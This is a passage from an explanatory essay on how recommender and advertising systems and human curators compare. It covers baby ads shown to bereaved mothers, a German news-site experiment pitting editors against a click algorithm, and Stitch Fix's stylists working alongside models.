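Brockell's letter lists the signs the companies could have used to infer her pregnancy. She had used the hashtags #30weekspregnant and #babybump, clicked on maternity wear, thanked friends for a baby shower, and given Amazon her due date for a gift registry. People produce such signs for months, and companies have reason to collect them because expectant parents buy a lot. *Digital Marketing of Breast-Milk Substitutes*, a review of research, notes that one announcement or one search about symptoms can now trigger baby advertisements on all of a person's devices. Facebook lets advertisers choose an audience by interest, so they don't need to infer anything themselves. Researchers in Calgary who wanted to recruit pregnant women in 2021 could pick "motherhood or baby shower" from its list of interests, as they report in *Social Media Recruitment Strategies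 to Recruit Pregnant Women*.

Signs of her son's death were fewer and came within days. She searched for "baby not moving", stopped posting for three days, and then published an announcement containing the word "stillborn", to which friends replied with about 200 crying faces. The first two signs are weak, because many worried women who type the same search have healthy babies, and people stop posting for many reasons. Facebook also doesn't automatically see what someone types into Google. The announcement was clear, but the advertising systems apparently didn't use it.

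A system that learns from averages gains little accuracy by recognizing stillbirths. Brockell's figure of 24,000 stillbirths a year in the United States is about one for every 160 births. A model that predicts a living baby for every woman late in pregnancy is therefore right 99.4% of the time, and recognizing every stillbirth could add only 0.6 percentage points.

The same proportions may explain what happened when she clicked "not relevant". Suppose that a bereaved mother is ten times as likely as other mothers to click this on an advertisement for maternity clothes. With one bereaved mother in every 160 births, there would be ten clicks from bereaved mothers for every 159 from the others, so 94% of the clicks would still come from women with a living baby. A model that takes the click to mean "she has given birth" will usually be right. But this guess does the most harm when it is wrong,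 and the click data doesn't record that harm. A mother who ignores a stroller advertisement because her son has died looks the same in the data as one who already owns a stroller.

Rarity can't explain everything, however. Pregnancy loss as a whole, which is mostly early miscarriage, is common, with estimates ranging from a fifth of known pregnancies to a quarter of all pregnancies. Any company that counted outcomes would notice a group of that size. Early losses are easier to miss because they often come before the public announcement, many people never post about them, and no advertiser is paying to stop reaching these women.

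### What women told researchers

Nazanin Andalibi studies social technology at the University of Michigan. For *Sensemaking and Coping After Pregnancy Loss*, Andalibi and Garcia (2021) interviewed American women who had recently lost a pregnancy. One could find no way to tell her app about her miscarriage and stop its messages comparing the baby to a banana, Andalibi writes in *Pregnancy apps and online spaces fail to support individuals grieving* (2021). Another kept getting advertisements for maternity clothes. An app can produce messages about a baby's size without machine learning, by counting weeks from a date the user typed in.

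Andalibi and Garcia call the harm "algorithmic symbolic annihilation". They mean that software built on the assumption that every wanted pregnancy ends well treats other pregnancies as if they didn't exist. Women who felt that algorithms applied this assumption to them said this hurt in itself, as well as reminding them of their loss.

Andalibi checked the features of 166 pregnancy-related apps for *Symbolic Annihilation through Design* (2021). About 72% had no provision for pregnancy loss, another 18% let users report a loss but offered no support, and the remaining 10% only linked to outside sources. These percentages count every app equally, however many people use it. Even when an app has the option to report a loss, it can be hard to find. In the popular app Pregnancy+, the only place to register one is hidden like the unsubscribe button in a spam email, according to *Pregnancy Apps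 and the Silencing of Loss*.

Samples in such interview studies are small. *Internet-Based Information Behavior After Pregnancy Loss* (Andalibi and Bowen, 2022), a related paper on how people look for information after a loss, draws on interviews with nine women, each lasting about an hour and a half. Andalibi shared a screening survey on social media that drew 49 responses, and nine respondents completed the process. They were between 31 and 42, eight were white, and most had a graduate degree.

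Nine long interviews are enough to establish that a harm exists and to trace it to a design, such as an app with no way to report a miscarriage. A company's click data would not have revealed this. But we can't estimate from nine interviews what share of bereaved parents see such messages or how many find them distressing. Women who hadn't minded the advertisements had less reason to volunteer, and some who suffered most may not have wanted to talk, so we don't know which way the sample is skewed.

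Measuring how often people see baby advertisements after a loss requires a record of the advertisements themselves. *Not so private* (University of Queensland, 2025) describes a study, led by Giselle Newton at the university, that collects such a record. Volunteers aged 16 to 44 install an app that recognises sponsored posts on their phone screens and uploads them. They also donate the list of interests that Meta, Facebook's parent company, has assigned to them, and the names of companies that have uploaded their details. In October 2025 the study was still recruiting, and Newton's examples of women who saw nappies and prams after a miscarriage were anecdotes. The study's records could show how often this happens among the volunteers if they also report their losses.

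### Asking, dismissing and correcting

Meyer's idea of asking people first suits a feature that appears once a year. The company needs no private information, and one question covers deaths, divorces and anything else that nobody thought to list. The question can also remind people of what happened, but much more mildly than a photograph. Asking before every advertisement would be tiresome, so people need some way to correct the system that chooses the advertisements.

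*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), written mainly by Microsoft researchers, offers a useful standard in its 18 guidelines, which 49 designers tested on 20 existing products. Two of the guidelines are to support efficient dismissal, meaning people can easily get rid of something they don't want, and efficient correction, meaning they can easily fix the system's mistakes. Another is that a system should ask or do less when it is unsure of a person's goals.

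Year in Review was hard to dismiss. Users could hide the advertisement through a drop-down menu, but Meyer called this "practically insider knowledge", and one of his readers said that the Facebook app on her phone crashed every time she tried. Brockell could dismiss single advertisements, but when Facebook asked why, none of the answers she describes let her say that she no longer wanted anything about babies. A product that followed the guidelines might have asked her whether to stop all advertisements about pregnancy and children. If she didn't answer, it could have stopped them for a few months, though this would have lost some sales to new parents.

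Letting people declare a change can work even better, because one statement replaces dozens of clicks. Some feeds now accept written instructions, so a user could describe the change in her own words. But declaring a loss also creates new sensitive data. In *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?*, Jo, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) installed 20 Android apps for tracking periods, fertility or pregnancy, entered invented details, and read what the apps sent to advertising companies. Five apps sent enough to reveal roughly what the user was doing. Two of these also sent details such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age.

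One of the two was What to Expect, which has over five million installations. When the researchers reported a pregnancy loss in it, the app sent Google's advertising service the number 17, apparently the week of the loss, in a field that had been empty in every other session. The developers may have been trying to hide the loss. Their code left the field for the user's stage blank after a loss, but so few other situations produced a blank that it revealed the loss. Jo and colleagues think the leak was an accident. They also found several apps that showed advertisements without sending any health data they could detect, so an app can let people report a loss and earn money from advertising without passing the report on.

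### Hiding a whole topic

A topic opt-out requires less of the user, because she can hide parenting advertisements without giving a reason. In 2018 Facebook offered this only for alcohol, pets and parenting, according to The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth* (2018). In *How to stop pregnancy ads following you after a loss*, the British charity Tommy's, which supports bereaved parents, lists seven steps for Facebook alone, including hiding advertisers one by one and deleting interests such as "Family" and "Pregnancy".

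Facebook's "See less" control may not do much. For *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), Castleman and Korolova recruited 110 Facebook users with young children and asked 46 of them, chosen at random, to mark "See less" for parenting. Over about two weeks, the share of parenting advertisements fell from 16.3% to 13.9% in that group and rose from 13.0% to 19.1% in the other. The difference was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the control does nothing, because the difference was in the expected direction and each person contributed only seven or eight advertisements per round. But it suggests that the control falls well short of switching a topic off.

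Women aged 25 to 45 seem to have benefited least. Among those who marked "See less", the share rose from 15.5% to 18.3%, while for everyone else who did so it fell from 18.7% to 4.1%. The control stops advertisers from selecting people by their interest in parenting, but Meta now encourages them to let its software find the audience from people's past behaviour. Castleman and Korolova suspect that the control therefore misses ads whose advertisers never selected "parenting". If they are right, it works worst for people who look most like typical mothers to the software, including women who have just lost a baby.

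Retailers have an easier task with their own emails because they control the mailing list. The British florist Bloom & Wild began letting customers opt out of Mother's Day emails in 2019, and many other shops have copied it. A customer who opts out can be fairly sure that the shop will send her nothing more about the day. But she has to opt out separately at every shop, and the email offering the choice also mentions Mother's Day.

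### Detecting a loss

Seven steps of settings are hard to work through in the first days of grief, and this is the best argument for detecting a loss automatically. Golpayegani (2021) argues in *Pregnancy Loss and Unethical Algorithms* that companies can't credibly call this impossible, since women search for symptoms of miscarriage and join support groups with unmistakable names. The paper reports no test of a detector, and errors would be a serious problem.

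Suppose that 1,000 of 160,000 women late in pregnancy will lose the baby, and that a detector catches 800 of these losses but wrongly flags 1% of the other 159,000 women, or 1,590. With 200 missed losses and 1,590 false alarms, it makes 1,790 errors. A system that assumes every baby lives makes only 1,000, so a team that judged the detector by overall accuracy would reject it. But a false alarm does little harm if flagging a woman only hides baby advertisements. The detector is then worth using as long as showing these advertisements to a bereaved mother is at least twice as bad as hiding them from one whose baby lives, and most people would surely put the ratio far higher.

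Golpayegani also suggests that advertisements could offer women suitable care after a loss. With this detector, two thirds of the women who got these offers would still be pregnant or have a healthy baby. The Los Angeles Times' *For pregnant women the internet can be a nightmare* (2022) describes how this kind of error feels. Adriana Lopez, pregnant for the first time, searched TikTok for posts about morning sickness, and during her first trimester her feed filled with videos about miscarriages. Companies should therefore use a detector only to remove material, not to add it.

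The other objection is that detecting a loss means more surveillance. Brockell answered that the surveillance had already happened. Companies "smart enough to realize that I'm pregnant", she wrote, could also realise that her baby had died and advertise accordingly, "or maybe just maybe, not at all". Her argument is persuasive about her own announcement, which she had posted publicly and Facebook already stored, but less so about private searches and silences, because a company would have to monitor everyone's to find the few that indicate a loss. A record of a loss can also be more dangerous than a record of a pregnancy. Since the Supreme Court ended federal protection for abortion in 2022, American women have had reason to fear that investigators will ask why a pregnancy ended.

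Companies could avoid much of this conflict by removing a woman from every category related to pregnancy and babies when she clicks "not relevant", instead of predicting which stage comes next. They would not need to know why she clicked. Some new parents would miss advertisements they might have liked, until their searches put them back in those categories.

Tanya O'Carroll, a campaigner in London, became pregnant in 2017. Within weeks, before she had told people in her private life, her Facebook advertisements filled with babies and motherhood, according to the BBC's *Facebook to stop targeting ads at UK woman after legal fight*. She sued Meta in 2022, arguing that its targeted advertising was direct marketing, which people in Britain have a legal right to refuse. Meta replied that advertisers could target only groups of at least 100 people, so the advertisements were not aimed at her as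 an individual. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, sided with her.

Meta settled on 21 March 2025 and agreed to stop using her personal data to target advertisements at her. It still rejected her claims and said that "no business can be mandated to give away its services for free". One of her solicitors told Computer Weekly that, because of the settlement, the court never ruled on the legal question. Other people covered by the same data protection rules can now send Meta a similar objection, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. A bereaved mother could object without mentioning her baby, and the objection would cover every topic. She might still see an advertisement for a pram, as anyone might, but not because Meta had worked out that she had been pregnant.

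## A German news site: editors and an algorithm compared for 20 weeks

A considerate person would probably have spared Meyer and Brockell, but companies rarely test people against software on the same audience. In the winter of 2017, one of Germany's largest news sites ran such a test on the simpler question of which articles readers click. On each visit, the site randomly showed the reader either the editors' homepage or a version in which an algorithm had chosen one of the articles.

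The detailed figures come from a working paper, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021). The journal Management Science published a revised version under the same title (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024). Its abstract still reports that the algorithm can get more clicks on average and that editors do relatively better when the algorithm has little data about a reader. It adds an estimate that the best combination of the two could raise clicks by up to 13%.

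### One slot on the homepage

The site has more than 20 million visitors a month, earns most of its money from advertising and has no paywall. Its homepage lists about 80 articles. Editors choose the articles and their order, and at any moment every reader sees the same list. In the experimental version, the top three articles stayed where they were and the algorithm picked the fourth from the rest of the page. The article it picked had typically been ten places lower.

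The fourth slot gets few of the site's clicks, about 28 per thousand visits compared with 726 for all the other slots combined. But the experiment covered 155 million visits, enough to detect very small differences. Readers were randomly assigned a version on each visit, so regular readers saw both versions many times.

Editors may have aims other than clicks. For example, an editor may put a dull but important story fourth, knowing that another story would get more clicks there. Claussen and colleagues argue that this matters little here, because the newsroom watched its traffic figures closely and the categories that drew the most clicks also got the most places on the homepage.

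### The click model

The site's data scientists adapted a method that Google engineers had published in 2010 for Google News. It has no neural network. It counts clicks in several hundred narrow categories and combines two kinds of data, what this reader has clicked on in the past and what everyone is clicking on now. Leaving out a factor for how much the reader clicks overall, the score of a category is

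score = c × (N × r + G) / (N + G).

c is the category's share of all readers' recent clicks, and N is the number of clicks in this reader's history. The ratio r compares the reader's share of clicks in the category with everyone else's at the time. If politics gets 60% of her clicks in an election week and 60% of everyone else's, r is 1 and the model doesn't treat her as a politics enthusiast. G is a fixed number that acts like a count of imaginary clicks that follow the general trend exactly.

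Suppose that politics is getting 30% of all clicks today and football 15%. One reader has in the past given football three times the usual share of her clicks (r = 3) and politics half the usual share (r = 0.5). With G set to 10, the scores depend on the length of her history:

| Past clicks | Politics | Football |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

The algorithm shows a new reader whatever is popular. After more than five clicks, it picks the winning category, which for this reader is football, and shows an article in that category from those already on the homepage. Two articles in the same category have the same score, even if one is much more important.

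*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reviews the method's results at Google. In a 34-day test, people clicked on its recommendations 30% more often than on those of an older system. They also visited the site 14% more often, but total clicks on the site did not rise, so people apparently clicked less on other parts of the page.

### Why the two averages disagree

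Over all 155 million visits, the fourth slot got 1.1% fewer clicks when the algorithm filled it than when editors did. Claussen and colleagues put more weight on an estimate that compares each reader's visits under the algorithm with the same reader's visits under the editors. In that comparison, the slot got 3.75% more clicks under the algorithm.

Such a comparison excludes readers who came only once, about whom the algorithm had no data, and leaves 138 million visits. Other infrequent readers are included but count for less. Someone with two visits has an even chance of getting the same version both times and so contributing nothing. On average, a reader with n visits has a weight proportional to n − 1, so two visits by one person count half as much as they would in a simple average, and a hundred visits count 99% as much.

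A rough calculation suggests that this can explain the disagreement. The working paper estimates that at a reader's first visit the algorithm lost about 8 clicks per thousand visits. If one-time visitors, who made 11% of all visits, reacted the same way, they would cancel almost the whole gain of 1 click per thousand among the others:

0.89 × 1.04 − 0.11 × 8 ≈ 0.05.

The low weight of other infrequent readers could account for the rest.

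Because the site assigned visits at random, the simple average, a loss of about 1%, is a fair estimate of what would have happened if the algorithm had filled the slot for everybody. The gain of nearly 4% describes people who come back, and it gives the most weight to regular readers.

The choice affects the working paper's profit estimate. Claussen and colleagues apply the 3.75% gain to all 120 million monthly clicks and estimate about $18,000 a month in extra advertising revenue, compared with about $7,000 for a data scientist's salary. With the simple average, advertising revenue would fall. The calculation also assumes that a gain in the fourth slot would apply to the whole page, including the top three places, where the algorithm was never tested.

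### How much history the algorithm needed

Editors got more clicks than the algorithm from readers with up to about three earlier visits. The algorithm did better from about five visits, and at 50 it got 18.5% more clicks. Beyond that, more history made little difference. Half of all visits came from readers with 16 or fewer earlier visits.

The site recognised people by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. The algorithm would therefore have treated a regular reader as new if she deleted her cookies or switched from her laptop to her phone. Some of the "new" readers for whom it did badly may have been reading the site for years.

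One estimate for new readers looks odd. At a first visit, the other slots also seem to have lost 66 clicks per thousand visits under the algorithm's version, more than twice as many as the fourth slot gets. It is hard to see how a dull fourth article could do so much damage, though it might make a few people stop scrolling. The figure comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the number of visits, and such a line can be well off at its ends, such as the first visit. The editors' advantage with new readers also shows up when the researchers group readers by number of visits, so it is more certain that the editors did better with these readers than how much better they did.

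Readers with unusual tastes are the closest thing in this experiment to out-of-distribution cases. Claussen and colleagues measured how far each reader's mix of categories was from other readers' mixes, using people who had visited the site before the experiment began. For readers close to the average, the algorithm did as well as the editors even without personal data, and after many visits it got about 7.5 more clicks per thousand than they did. For unusual readers, it began about 10 clicks per thousand behind the editors and ended about 5 ahead. When the site had more visitors the previous day, the algorithm's early recommendations improved only for people with ordinary tastes, because even a large number of other readers' clicks is little help in predicting what someone with different tastes will read.

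Readers may simply have liked the feeling of a personal recommendation. They did not know about the experiment, but some might have guessed. In a separate online test with about 1,400 people, the researchers put the label "Recommended for you" on a randomly chosen article. The label had no measurable effect on clicks, so the choice of article is the more likely cause.

*Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (Kizielewicz, 2023) reports that experienced editors did better against the algorithm than less experienced editors did.

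### Six days of stale data

On 1 January 2018, the algorithm stopped receiving new data about individual readers, and nobody noticed for six days. Someone had written 2017 into the code as a fixed year, so the program looked for clicks from January 2017, found none, and kept using reading histories that ended in December 2017.

When the same readers' visits were compared, the algorithm was ahead of the editors during the rest of December and January but fell about 11% behind in those six days. It lost roughly another click per thousand visits each day, though the loss was smaller for readers who had visited often before New Year.

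This is a surprisingly large effect for a week's data, since people who like football on 31 December still like it on 6 January. The formula suggests that readers with few past clicks were affected most. Six missing days hardly change N or r for a reader with hundreds of past clicks, but all week the model had no clicks from anyone who first came to the site on 1 January, and only four from someone who had clicked four times before then. A regular reader's interests can also change within days, for instance when she starts following a trial.

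The editors worked with the same week's news, so a dull or exciting week can't by itself explain the result. The error happened only once, and people read differently on holiday, so the algorithm might have done badly at New Year anyway. But a holiday effect should have weakened as people went back to work, and the gap grew instead, which makes stale data the better explanation.

Unlike Instacart's model in March 2020, this one didn't need a new rule, only its inputs back.

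### Days with surprising news

The working paper identifies surprising news in two ways. One uses dates in early 2018 when Germans suddenly searched Google for "GroKo SPD" (about a coalition government with the Social Democrats), the German word for "resignation", or "gold medal" (during the Winter Olympics). The other uses the site's traffic. For each of the ten most popular categories, the researchers divided the day's clicks by the standard deviation of that category's daily clicks. They called a day "high-variance" if the result was above 4 for any category, which was true of about one day in five.

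On high-variance days, the algorithm got about 3% fewer clicks on the fourth slot than the editors did from the same readers. On other days it got about 4% more.

The traffic measure is only a rough guide to surprise, because it does not subtract a category's usual traffic. A category that averages 300,000 clicks a day with a standard deviation of 60,000 scores 5 on an average day. The measure therefore picks out busy days, some of which were predictable.

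The comparison of all clicks on busy and ordinary days is better evidence that editors had an advantage than the results for particular events. On gold-medal days, sports articles in the fourth slot got fewer clicks under the algorithm than under the editors, but this could be only because the editors showed every reader a medal story while the algorithm showed many readers something else. On the political dates, the algorithm still got more clicks on politics articles than the editors did, though its lead shrank.

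Ananya Sen, one of the researchers, attributed this to a lack of data on breaking news, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New research examines algorithms vs editors*. The model's design suggests other reasons. It updated its scores once a day, so a resignation at noon might not have counted until the next morning. It also scored categories rather than articles, so an unexpected gold medal would have received the same winter sports score as a report on snow conditions, though an editor who had read both could tell them apart.

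Both versions included the editors' top three articles, so the big news appeared in each. The algorithm could do worse than the editors only in choosing the story after those. A test that let the algorithm fill the top slot on the day of a resignation might have found a much larger difference, in either direction.

### The best combination

A simple way to combine the two would be to show the editors' article to readers with up to three earlier visits and use the algorithm for everyone else. In the working paper, about 65% of visits came from readers with more history than that, and the algorithm's gain levelled off at around 18.5%, so this rule could add at most roughly 12% to clicks on the fourth slot. Going back to the editors on busy days might add a little more. Peukert and colleagues give a similar figure, 13%, for the best combination, but they calculated it and did not test such a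 homepage on readers. If the 13% refers to the fourth slot, it amounts to about 0.4% of the site's clicks.

Editors had chosen all 80 articles in the experiment, so the algorithm's results already depended on human judgment. At worst, it could promote an article that a professional had thought good enough for the homepage. We don't know how it would have done with everything the site published, including stories the editors had rejected. The experiment also tested only one fairly simple algorithm at one outlet, and Kizielewicz reports that the researchers thought the findings might apply only to news sites funded by advertising.

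This experiment also measured success by clicks. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a study of Japan's most popular news app in which low-quality articles often drew many clicks, but people were less likely to read them to the end. When the app recommended only high-quality articles, sales through the ads between them rose. A site that judges its algorithm by clicks on headlines could miss this gain, even if revenue is its only goal.

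### Narrower reading

The working paper also reports that the algorithm narrowed what people read. To measure this, the paper squares the share of a reader's clicks that goes to each broad category, such as politics or sport, and adds up the squares. Someone who divides her clicks evenly between two categories scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and someone who reads only one scores 1.

The average for clicks on the fourth slot was about 0.75, and it was about 6% higher under the algorithm. For a reader with two categories, that is like going from an 85/15 split to an 88/12 split. The effect was larger for readers who had read narrowly before the experiment, and it grew as people made more visits.

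Claussen and colleagues call this a "rabbit hole", which seems too strong. The algorithm's only purpose was to fill the slot from a reader's favourite category, so her clicks there were almost bound to become less varied. The other slots, which received about 97% of the clicks, kept the editors' order. To show that people's news reading had narrowed overall, the researchers would need the same measure for the entire page.

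The finding is also less well established than the results on clicks. The published abstract does not mention it. The analysis of narrower reading was in the second part of the earlier paper, and Sen writes that the journal article replaces only the first. The trial's entry in a public registry, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019), *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, lists clicks as the main outcome and no others. It dates from June 2019, more than a year after the experiment ended, so it can't show which comparisons the researchers had planned before they saw the data.

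### What other newsrooms found

The closest later test took place at Aftenposten, a large Norwegian newspaper. For a month, Holzleitner and colleagues compared its usual ranking of articles with one that based 20% of each article's score on a personal recommendation. Readers who got the personal version clicked more, scrolled less and spent more time on the articles they opened. They also read a wider variety of articles and relied less on the most popular ones. Three of the six researchers worked for Schibsted, the paper's owner.

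This result and the apparently opposite German one can both be true, because a group's reading can become more varied while each member's becomes less so. For example, four people might all read the same two articles, one on politics and one on sport. After personalisation, each reads two articles on her favourite subject, and no two people read the same article. The group now reads eight different articles instead of two, but each person reads about one subject instead of two. Only a person-by-person measure, like the German one, would detect that narrowing. However, the Norwegian test includes evidence of more varied exposure as well as wider coverage, and it looked at the homepage as a whole. It is a good reason to doubt that mild personalisation must narrow people's reading.

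Studies comparing what editors and algorithms select, rather than what people then read, have had mixed results. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020) found that a Dutch newspaper's recommendations were more diverse than its editors' lists. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) found the reverse in Apple's news app, where the section chosen by people drew on a wider range of sources and had less celebrity news than the one chosen by an algorithm. But Apple's algorithm hardly personalised its selection and offered everyone much the same trending stories, so one would expect it to favour popular entertainment.

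Another Norwegian newspaper, VG, has editors and an algorithm fill places on the same homepage. *Empowering Editors*, by Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, looked at 272 subscriber-only articles shown there in June 2023. People clicked on the algorithm's selections about 3% of the time and on the editors' about 2%. These figures are so heavily rounded that the algorithm's true rate could be anywhere from almost the same as the editors' to more than double it. The comparison was also not an experiment. The algorithm could not pick articles that editors had already taken, and the two had different positions on the page. Both covered about the same range of topics, but the algorithm spread its choices over many more of the available articles.

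Studies so far have found fairly consistently that personalisation gets more clicks from known readers, but the evidence on variety is mixed. None of these later studies repeated the German test of surprising news days.

The New York Times has built its editors' knowledge of such days into its system. In an account published by Nieman Lab, the newspaper describes a "bandit", an algorithm that tries out stories and shows more of those that do well. The system combines the bandit's results with a measure of each story's importance, which editors can set themselves or the system can infer from how long they have kept the story in a prominent place on the homepage. Editors can also pin a story to the top, so a story about a resignation at noon can lead the page before anyone has clicked on it.

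## Stitch Fix and Spotify: human choice after and before the algorithm

At the New York Times, editors and an algorithm both influence where the same story appears. At Stitch Fix and Spotify, people and algorithms work one after the other. Stitch Fix is an American company that picks clothes for its customers and sends them. In its original service, an algorithm suggests clothes and a human stylist makes the final choice. At Spotify, the music streaming service, editors collect suitable songs for some playlists, and an algorithm then picks from them for each listener.

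### How Stitch Fix fills a box

A new client tells Stitch Fix her sizes, her budget and how she likes clothes to fit, and she can rate pictures of clothes in the company's app. Stitch Fix then sends her a box of clothes to try on at home, and she pays for what she keeps and returns the rest. Brad Klingenberg, then the company's chief algorithms officer, said in SuperDataScience's *Human-in-the-Loop Algorithms in Retail* (2020) that each box carried a $20 styling fee, which was deducted from the price of anything the client kept, and that a client who kept five items got a discount.

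Before a stylist chooses clothes for a client, models score the stock for that client. Klingenberg's predecessor, Eric Colson, said in Fast Forward Labs' *Human-Machine Algorithms* (2016) that these models included neural networks, matrix factorisation and simpler statistical methods. Matrix factorisation, which Netflix used on its table of members and videos, tended to work badly on clothes. The average client gave feedback on about five items a month, and the stock changed so fast that Stitch Fix's table of clients and clothes stayed almost empty.

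The factorisation machine, one method that worked better, can also learn from attributes such as a garment's fabric or a client's preferred fit. It can score a new linen blouse that has no sales record by drawing on the sales records of other linen clothes.

Stitch Fix used deep learning for a narrower task. Most clients used Pinterest to save pictures of clothes they liked. AlexNet, the 2012 image network, turned each picture into a list of numbers, and software searched the stock for items with similar numbers.

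The stylist sees the models' suggestions and picks every item in the box. The client can say what was wrong with the items she returns, such as a shirt being too big. Her purchases, returns and comments become training data. They are probably a better target than clicks, since someone who pays for a jacket usually wants it. But the discount for keeping all five items gives a client who loves four of them a reason to keep a fifth that she doesn't much like, and that purchase would count as a success in the training data.

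### What stylists know and what they get wrong

Clients can write a note to their stylist when they order a box. Klingenberg gave the example of a client who was going on holiday and wanted something for the beach. He said even the best language software of the time had difficulty matching a stylist's understanding of such a request.

The holiday resembles Professor Glotz's broken leg, because no record of past purchases would reveal it. A new job or a pregnancy could matter in the same way. Unlike the broken leg, the holiday was already in Stitch Fix's database, in a note whose text its models couldn't fully use. Language models have become much better at reading since 2020, so this advantage of stylists has probably shrunk.

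In a different kind of example from Colson, an image network can distinguish leopard print from cheetah print but has not learned that a woman who likes one will very likely enjoy the other. A model could learn this from sales if enough clients had bought both. A stylist knows it without sales data, which helps when the stock keeps changing.

Stylists also make mistakes that models help to correct. Colson described a stylist who sends a tall client something she thinks suits tall people and gets a delighted reply. She then associates the item with tall clients and overlooks the hundreds of times it didn't work. Feedback also reaches stylists so late that they have forgotten why they chose an item, so Stitch Fix built a practice version of its software that used past shipments to simulate a client's reaction immediately.

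Colson became interested in combining people and models while working at Netflix. A model there that predicted how many people would watch a film badly underestimated the audience for some obscure films with average ratings. Anyone who looked at the website could see why, because the cover pictures showed women in provocative poses. The team built a small app in which employees marked such covers, then added their answers to the model as a new input. The employees supplied a missing fact and the model still made the prediction, whereas a stylist makes the decision herself.

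### Learning from stylists and clients

Each box gives Stitch Fix data on which suggested items the stylist picked and which of those the client kept. Klingenberg said the models learn from both.

Predicting what stylists will pick is different from predicting what clients will keep. If stylists love jumpsuits but clients usually return them, a model trained on stylists' picks will go on suggesting jumpsuits. It will look accurate and save stylists time while repeating their mistake. Predicting what clients keep is closer to what the company wants, but the company can observe this only for clothes that a stylist sent.

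Suppose 1,000 clients look identical in the data the models use, but 100 of them have written that they are going to the beach. Stylists send a linen dress to those 100, and 60 keep it. Of the other 900, only 45 (5%) would have kept it. In the records, 60% of the clients who were sent the dress kept it, but if the company sent it to all 1,000, only 105 (10.5%) would keep it.

Netflix's correction for exposure bias doesn't help here. A tenth of these clients received the dress, and dividing 60 by 0.1 gives 600 out of 1,000, which is still 60%. The correction works if the dress is sent at random among clients who are similar in the data the model can use. Here stylists chose the clients using the notes, which the model can't use, so their knowledge improves the boxes but makes the training data more misleading.

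Disagreements between stylists and models can help engineers find what the models miss. If clients keep low-ranked items more often than the model predicted, the stylists who sent them probably knew something the model didn't account for, and engineers may find it in the clients' notes. High-ranked items that stylists reject are harder to learn from. A stylist may have read that the client hates wool, or she may just dislike ruffles herself. Since the item is never sent, engineers can't see whether the client would have kept it.

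Stylists' freedom to ignore suggestions also makes experiments harder to interpret. Suppose a new ranking would raise the share of items that clients keep from 50% to 55% if stylists always followed it, but they follow it for only a fifth of the items. The share then rises by one point instead of five. Because the number of boxes needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, this test needs about 25 times as many. Counting only the items for which stylists followed the new ranking could bias the result, because they may follow it mainly in easy cases.

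A bad ranking can be just as hard to detect. If it puts ski jackets at the top in July, stylists will skip them and clients will notice nothing. Engineers who looked only at returns might conclude that the new ranking was harmless, and then use it somewhere that has no stylists.

### Yoga pants in 2020

Many of Stitch Fix's clients began working from home in the spring of 2020. Tatsiana Maskalevich, the company's director of data science, said sales of yoga pants, leggings and similar clothes rose 350% in one quarter, as Pressman reports. Stylists had to anticipate what clients wanted because the algorithms lagged behind.

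This was concept shift, since a client with the same profile now wanted different clothes. The stylists knew the reason without any data because the same thing was happening to them and their friends. New evidence also reached Stitch Fix's models more slowly than Instacart's, which could retrain on a week of shoppers' marks, because many Stitch Fix clients received a box only once a month and then had to try everything on and return what they didn't want.

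Maskalevich's account is plausible, but it comes from the company and doesn't include evidence of how well the stylists did. Stitch Fix could have measured this by checking whether clients kept more of the items that stylists chose that spring against the models' recommendations.

### Freestyle: a feed without a stylist's approval

Stitch Fix later added Freestyle, a shop where clients choose items from a personal feed. The algorithm recommends the items without a stylist making the final choice. The feed shows items as parts of complete outfits, but the company had little data on what makes a good outfit. Gardiol explains in *Experts in-the-Loop at Stitch Fix* how stylists helped supply this data.

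Every day, Stitch Fix took a random sample of the outfits that its algorithm had shown to clients, and experienced stylists judged them against written criteria. Engineers used these judgments to learn which kinds of mistakes were common. The company also used them to train a second model that estimates, before a client sees an outfit, how likely it is to have a problem.

A random sample measures common faults well. If stylists check 500 outfits and find fault with 6%, the true rate is probably between 4% and 8%. But a fault that affects one outfit in 10,000 would turn up in a daily sample of that size only about once every 20 days, and by then many clients might have seen similar outfits. In the original service, by contrast, a stylist looks at every box before it ships.

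Stylists also put together new outfits from the current stock. Fashions and stock change constantly, so the company wanted fresh examples to keep the outfit model up to date. Gardiol reports that clients liked these outfits in an early test, and that training the model on them raised revenue, though she doesn't say by how much, and raised an internal measure of quality by 14%. The quality measure came from the stylists' own checks, so part of the 14% may only reflect the algorithm learning to make outfits the way stylists do. That would still be useful if clients share the stylists' taste, and the rise in revenue suggests that they do to some extent.

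### Stylists and AI up to 2026

Stitch Fix has since added more automation and more human contact. In 2025 it launched an AI style assistant that suggests outfits in conversation, using what the company knows about the client. Around the same time it began testing Stylist Connect, which lets clients ask a stylist for advice between orders, according to Customer Experience Dive.

Stitch Fix's sales are a poor test of any of this. The company had over three million active clients in early 2020 and about four million when Gardiol wrote, but only 2.3 million in the spring of 2026, after a slight increase that was the first quarterly rise since 2021 (Howland, 2026, *Is Stitch Fix proving naysayers wrong?*). Revenue per client had reached a record $578. Revenue for the financial year rose 6.4% to $1.3 billion, but by September the company no longer expected its number of clients to grow in 2027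 (Howland, 2026, *Stitch Fix keeps sales expectations in check as it loses active clients*).

PYMNTS's *Stitch Fix Reverses Client Decline by Revamping Personal Shopping Features* (2026) credits the revenue growth to a better client experience and a better range of clothes. If the new clothes were more attractive, clients would have bought more of them even with the old algorithm. We can't blame the algorithm for the lost clients either, since many other things changed in those years.

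### Spotify's editors choose first

Editors alone make some of Spotify's playlists, such as the hip-hop list RapCaviar, and algorithms make others, such as Discover Weekly. Since 2017, Spotify has also made playlists using both, a method it calls "algotorial". Spotify's *Humans + Machines* explains the method using the playlist Songs to Sing in the Car.

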